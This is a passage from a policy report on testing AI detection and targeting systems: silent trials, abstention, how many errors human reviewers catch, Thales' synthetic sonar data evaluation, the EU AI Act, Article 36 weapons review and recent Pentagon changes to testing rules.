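In a silent trial, the system runs on live data in the place where it will be used. Nobody acts on its alerts, but testers check them afterwards. This is an efficient way to measure false alarms, because when nearly everyone is harmless, testers need to investigate only the people the system flags. A silent trial of Evolv's scanners in Baltimore City would have revealed on the first day that they produced roughly 4,200 alerts a morning, without stopping any students.

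A silent trial is much less useful for measuring misses than false alarms, because nobody checks the people the system did not flag. It also can't show how people will behave once alerts have consequences. For example, smugglers may change their routes, and guards may start to trust the alerts.

Alerts are harder to check when the label is "member of an armed group", because analysts need evidence other than the phone records the software used. Without that evidence, the trial measures only whether the analysts agree with the software.

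Abstention means the system gives no label when its confidence is low. Suppose it mislabels 200 of 10,000 people, and 120 of those errors are among the 1,000 people about whom it is least confident. If it abstains on those 1,000, its error rate falls from 2 per cent of everyone to 0.9 per cent of the people it still labels. This works only if the system is wrong more often when its confidence is low. The Air Force's overconfident missile program, for example, might rarely have abstained.

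Operators must also decide what happens to people the system leaves unlabelled. At a border, officers might interview them, and travellers from groups missing from the training data would then face more interviews than others. In war, Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. If a targeting system gives no label, attackers should therefore treat that as a reason not to attack, unless other evidence settles the doubt.

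### How many mistakes human reviewers catch

Nearly every operator in these cases relies on a person to correct the software. The best figures on how well that works with real strangers come from London, where Fussey and Murray of the University of Essex evaluated the Metropolitan Police's trials of live face recognition in 2019. The software produced 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and accepted 26. They lost four of the 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, 14 of whom were the wrong person.

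If all 16 rejected matches were wrong, the officers caught 16 of 30 known mistakes. Their review raised the share of correct matches from about one in five to just over one in three, which is a real improvement but far from the perfect filter that ZeroEyes promised its customers. The sample is small, and officers may have been quicker to accept a match because acting on it meant only a conversation in the street.

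Training does not necessarily solve the problem. In a 2014 experiment by White, Kemp and colleagues, Australian passport officers compared photographs with the people standing in front of them. They accepted about 14 per cent of the photographs that showed somebody else.

A second reviewer helps more if they have different evidence from the first, such as another camera or a call to someone at the scene. If two reviewers each missed half of the false alarms independently, a quarter would get through. But two people who look at the same blurred image of a clarinet are likely to make the same mistake, so more than a quarter would probably get through.

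Operators could test their reviewers the way airports test baggage screeners with threat image projection. A military command could insert known civilians and schools into the queue of proposed targets and count how many its staff approve, provided it removed them before anyone could act on them. The result would show whether 20 seconds per person, the time officers described for Lavender, is enough.

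Human review was a central subject of a hearing held in Washington on 16 September 2026 by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives that can't pass laws. According to the commission's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the hearing would examine the humanitarian and human rights implications of military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The London figures support the narrower point that a person's approval doesn't prove the label is right.

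### Testing the synthetic data itself

A developer might catch some problems earlier by testing the simulated data before anyone trains a system on it. Thales' *Evaluating Synthetic Data's Effectiveness* (2025) proposes a method for this. Thales makes sonar and other defence equipment, so it has a commercial interest in convincing customers that synthetic data can be trustworthy, though its published results are unflattering.

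The task was to detect an object among seabed clutter in acoustic images. Thales had 28 real images of the object and about 1,250 real images without it. It also had about 1,250 synthetic images of each kind, which software had rendered and a generative model had then restyled. The test works as follows:

1. Set aside some real and some synthetic images for testing.
2. Train one model on real images, one on synthetic images and others on mixtures.
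3. Choose each model's alarm threshold on separate validation images.
4. Test every model on the real and the synthetic test images and compare the scores. If the synthetic data is good, the scores should be nearly the same.

The table shows two scores. The ranking score measures how well a model ranks images that contain the object above images that don't, regardless of the threshold. The F2 score combines precision and recall at the chosen threshold and gives recall more weight.

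| Training images | Ranking, real test | Ranking, synthetic test | F2, real test | F2, synthetic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Mixed | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Synthetic | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.98 |

The synthetic data failed Thales' standard because its images with and without the object were too easy to tell apart and had less fine detail than real ones. However, the model trained only on synthetic images had the best ranking score of the three on real images. Its threshold was set using synthetic validation images, so its F2 score of 0.17 may be due more to the threshold than to what the model learned. Setting the threshold with a few real images might have recovered much of its performance. The mixed training sets included 11 real images of the object, which left at most 17 for validation and testing, so even large differences between the models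 are uncertain.

A small difference between the two scores doesn't show that a model is good. The model trained on real images had almost equal ranking scores on both tests, and both were poor. Among the mixtures, the one with the highest F2 score on real images (0.85) had a difference of 0.25, while another had a difference of 0.04 but scored 0.75 on real images. A buyer should judge the model by its score on real data and use the difference to judge the images.

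Thales warns that its measures will almost never give a plain yes or no, and that a method suited to one dataset may not suit another. Thales also could not have tested for concept shift this way, because nobody disputes the label of an object on the seabed. Someone who knows the real village would need to review the labels in a check of synthetic people.

No rule specifically requires such a check. Mantellassi describes the governance of synthetic data as immature in both civilian and military settings. The experts at the seminar disagreed on whether synthetic data needs its own rules. Some companies see it as a way around strict data laws, while critics want new rules because it carries many of the same risks as real data.

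### Police and borders under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring tests on the people a system will meet. Developers of high-risk systems must use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The data must also take account of the place, context and behaviour the system is meant for. Many police and border uses count as high-risk, including lie detectors and most face recognition. A lie detector trained on 32 volunteers, as iBorderCtrl's was, would have difficulty meeting that standard.

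The Act also requires logs and human oversight, and includes a warning that people tend to trust machines too much. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face, two people normally have to confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities.

The EU AI Act requires test data to be "sufficiently representative" but sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of test subjects, so the phrase might mean 60 people from a group or 3,000. For most police and border uses other than biometric identification, developers assess their own compliance, so an outsider may learn about a weak test only after something goes wrong.

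These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses described here. Supporters of the delay argued that developers could not comply before the technical standards were ready. The delay also gives authorities another 16 months to introduce such systems without meeting the duties. The Act doesn't bind British police or UK border authorities. It also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an EU company that trains a tank detector on rendered images has no duty under the Act to test it on real tanks.

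### Legal review of new weapons

Military systems fall under a different rule, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

One legal question in an Article 36 review is whether an attacker can direct the weapon at a military target. For a weapon that relies on image recognition, the answer depends on its error rates where it will be used, so the lawyers need test results from similar conditions. The article does not set an acceptable error rate or require states to publish their reviews, and no international body checks them. It is also unclear when a retrained model becomes a new weapon, or whether software that only proposes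 targets counts as a means of warfare. A state that interprets the article narrowly could exclude from review the systems behind many of the wartime cases.

### What the Pentagon requires

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also requires realistic testing, including against adversaries who try to defeat the weapon, but doesn't specify how many trials are enough. Senior officials must approve some types of weapon before development and again before fielding. The directive covers weapon systems, so software like Maven, which gives staff a list of targets, seems to fall largely outside it.

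President Trump ordered an update to the directive in June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Washinmura's *White House to Accelerate AI for National Security* (2026) gives the deadline as 90 days, or early September, but no new version seems to have appeared by mid-November. The memorandum also calls for systems in service to be robust and controllable, and for yearly reviews of AI guidance, according to the White House statement that Gokmen quotes in *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise* (2026).

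Observers disagree about where US policy is heading. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC calls the memorandum's promises about civil liberties lip service. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes the same memorandum as a sign of a more cautious approach. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring says the new directive could radically change US policy. The wording on testing will show who is right, and the 2023 rules remain the best guide until it is public.

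In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. The office oversees tests of weapons under realistic conditions and reports to Congress. Hegseth argued that much of its work duplicated that of the armed services. The services still run their own tests, but fewer people outside them now check whether those tests were realistic.

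He went further in his AI strategy of January 2026, telling the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't fully do what its users intend. He also listed testing and certification rules among the possible barriers to fast adoption, and created a board that can waive requirements not set by law.

Later plans would bring testing closer to the units that want the weapons. In September 2026, Hegseth ordered preparations for a new autonomous warfare command, with a purchasing process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. A Senate bill would give a similar command authority over its own operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Testers who work beside operators may learn faster which conditions matter, but they answer to a commander whose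 success depends on fielding the system.

A memorandum of 28 September aims to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should generally complete their review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. Officials can give interim approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. Hegseth reissued the memorandum in November, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

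The armed services are also barred from repeating a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to the department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. This prevents pointless repetition, but the announcement doesn't specify whether a new location is a material change. It can be for a detector. The German Aerospace Center's drone detector, for example, missed more drones in front of buildings than in front of trees.

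### Field first or test first

Supporters of faster fielding argue that a base left waiting for a drone defence may lose soldiers to an attack that an imperfect system would have stopped. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating", citing what adversaries can do and what the US had learned in Iran. His examples, in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, were autonomous systems that search for mines and an interceptor that would have 90 seconds to hit a hypersonic missile. He said the rules should vary with the level of risk.

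Opponents of long tests can also point to distribution shift. Enemies change their drones and tactics, so a two-year test may measure performance against equipment that nobody uses any more. Developers who get data back from the front can retrain their systems within weeks.

Those who want testing first reply that an unreliable weapon is a military problem as well as a humanitarian one. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, one of whom teaches at the US Army War College, expect poorly validated systems to cause friendly fire and to do worse in combat than in exercises. They want extra oversight for any system that depends on machine learning and contributes to decisions about lethal force, which would cover Maven, even if the system only advises and a human approves the attack. The Associated Press reported that Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US special operations, also said troops have to be "very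 careful" about how they adopt AI for lethal purposes. In September, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that putting adoption ahead of governance may already have led to faulty operations, according to *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026).

The case for learning from use is strongest where errors are easy to see, as they were in the X-62A's test flights. Michael's mines and missiles are similar because there is little dispute about what they are. The case is much weaker for software that labels people, because attackers who kill a wrongly labelled farm labourer may record the death as a success.

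Silent trials are a partial compromise. A new model could run on live frontline footage from its first week, so its developers would see current conditions, but nobody would attack anyone because of its labels. A silent trial would not help a base that needs protection immediately, and it requires analysts with time to find out who the flagged people are.
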